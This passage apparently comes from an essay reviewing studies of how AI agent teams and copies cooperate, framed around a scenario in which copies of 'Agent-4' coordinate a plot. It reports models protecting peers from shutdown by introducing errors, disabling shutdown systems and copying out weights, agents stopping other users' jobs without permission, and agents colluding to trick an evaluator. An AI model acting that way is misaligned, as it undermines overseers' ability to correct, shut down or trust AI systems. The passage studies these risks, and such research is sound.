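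The single agents usually put more weight on safety than the teams did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 5 for the older Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models didn't always have larger gaps. On the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

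Much of the safety gap between teams and single agents in the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients and to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

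Group chats and reviews of each other's work didn't reliably help. The best solution was to put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager document the safety requirements. This brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent.

Each agent in these teams had its own context and could share only files and messages. Agent-4's copies share memories, and their training rewards them for joint results, so they might avoid this problem. Agent-4 could also appoint a leader, as the researchers did. Humans therefore shouldn't count on disorganisation to stop a plot, although a collective that grew quickly might still overlook things that a single agent would catch.

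Copies can also coordinate badly because they are too similar. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between a service that could complete six jobs and one that could complete two. If all nine chose the larger service, they would complete only six jobs instead of eight. Agents wasted less capacity when each received a different random number than when they all received the same one.

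Similarity helps copies when they have to do the same thing, as when every isolated copy of Agent-4 tells the same first lie, but hinders them when they have to divide up work without communicating. Real copies could use different random numbers or assign roles in advance, so this problem seems easy to solve if they can prepare.

### Agents with different users

Cooperation is harder when each agent works for a different user. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested five recent models in 77 situations where several users shared a limited resource, such as computing power or a clinic's appointments. They compared teams of agents, one for each user, to a single agent that served all the users.

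In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% if they could send messages and 7% if they couldn't. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share of agents that took any action fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen, so quadrupling the team only raised the number of active agents from about three to four.

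GPT and Qwen agents stopped or reduced other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Claude Opus 5 never did. A separate Claude model judged whether the agents had permission, and the researchers didn't check its judgments against human ones.

Communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could send direct messages met patients' needs in 69.5% of cases, compared with 81.0% for agents that could only use shared notes and the calendar. When the messaging team was told more clearly to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking, its success rate rose to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

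The results suggest that shared weights are not enough to make copies cooperate. Agent-4's copies might face similar difficulties when they work for rival governments in the AI Futures Project scenario. But the agents in the experiment had no common goal, so the results don't show that copies with the same long-term goal would fail to cooperate.

### Loyalty to copies and other AIs

AIs might cooperate without a formal deal if they favoured their own kind. All eight models in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect another model without being asked to. Their methods included deliberately introducing errors, disabling shutdown systems and copying out model weights.

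Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers weren't sure why models protected other models from shutdown. They suggested that the models might be imitating human loyalty, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. If such behaviour is common outside tests, it is a problem for plans in which AIs monitor each other. It doesn't show that AIs would share power, because an AI could protect another from shutdown and still compete with it for resources.

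Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on incidents outside these games that involved OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face in 2026. In their account, agents working together to trick an evaluator sometimes ended their own runs to get information for others. This somewhat supports *AI 2027*'s assumption that individual copies would accept shutdown to help a collective, although the agents were pursuing a task and not a plan to take over.

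Yudkowsky argued that AIs could cooperate by working out how the others think. Some models already reason roughly like this. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told models how similar they were to the other player. As the stated similarity rose, more of them reasoned that the other player would probably make the same choice, so cooperating was better. This reasoning appeared in up to 96% of cases. But some models, including GPT models, treated the other player's choice as independent of their own and defected even at 100% similarity.

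Telling models that they are playing against themselves can have opposite effects depending on their instructions. In a game about contributing to a common fund, described in *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), most models instructed to be selfish gave more when told this, while most instructed to help the group gave less. The differences were at most four points.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models gave extra weight to a consensus within their own group and discounted one among outsiders, and that the discounting was the stronger effect. The models favoured groups of AIs most, but didn't discount a consensus among humans. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), teams of different models cooperated less well when the agents could see which model family each belonged to. This might make an alliance between AIs from different companies harder,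 though a label would probably matter less to an AI that could inspect its partner.

These loyalties may be shallow. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put agents from 18 OpenAI and Claude models into about 4,400 small societies with arbitrary group labels. The agents favoured their own group mainly because they had seen its members favour each other. When Chen gave 15 of the models invented histories in which everyone was treated equally, the favouritism almost disappeared. When the histories showed their group favouring the other group, the agents favoured the other group too. Stronger models paid more attention than weaker ones to an individual's record when it conflicted with the group's.

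If later AIs learn loyalty in the same way, whether they cooperate could depend more on their history than on their weights. Copies that had always helped each other might stay united, while copies that had worked for rival governments might learn to treat each other as rivals. An AI with a fixed long-term goal could behave differently, because it would have a reason to cooperate even with a copy that had opposed it.
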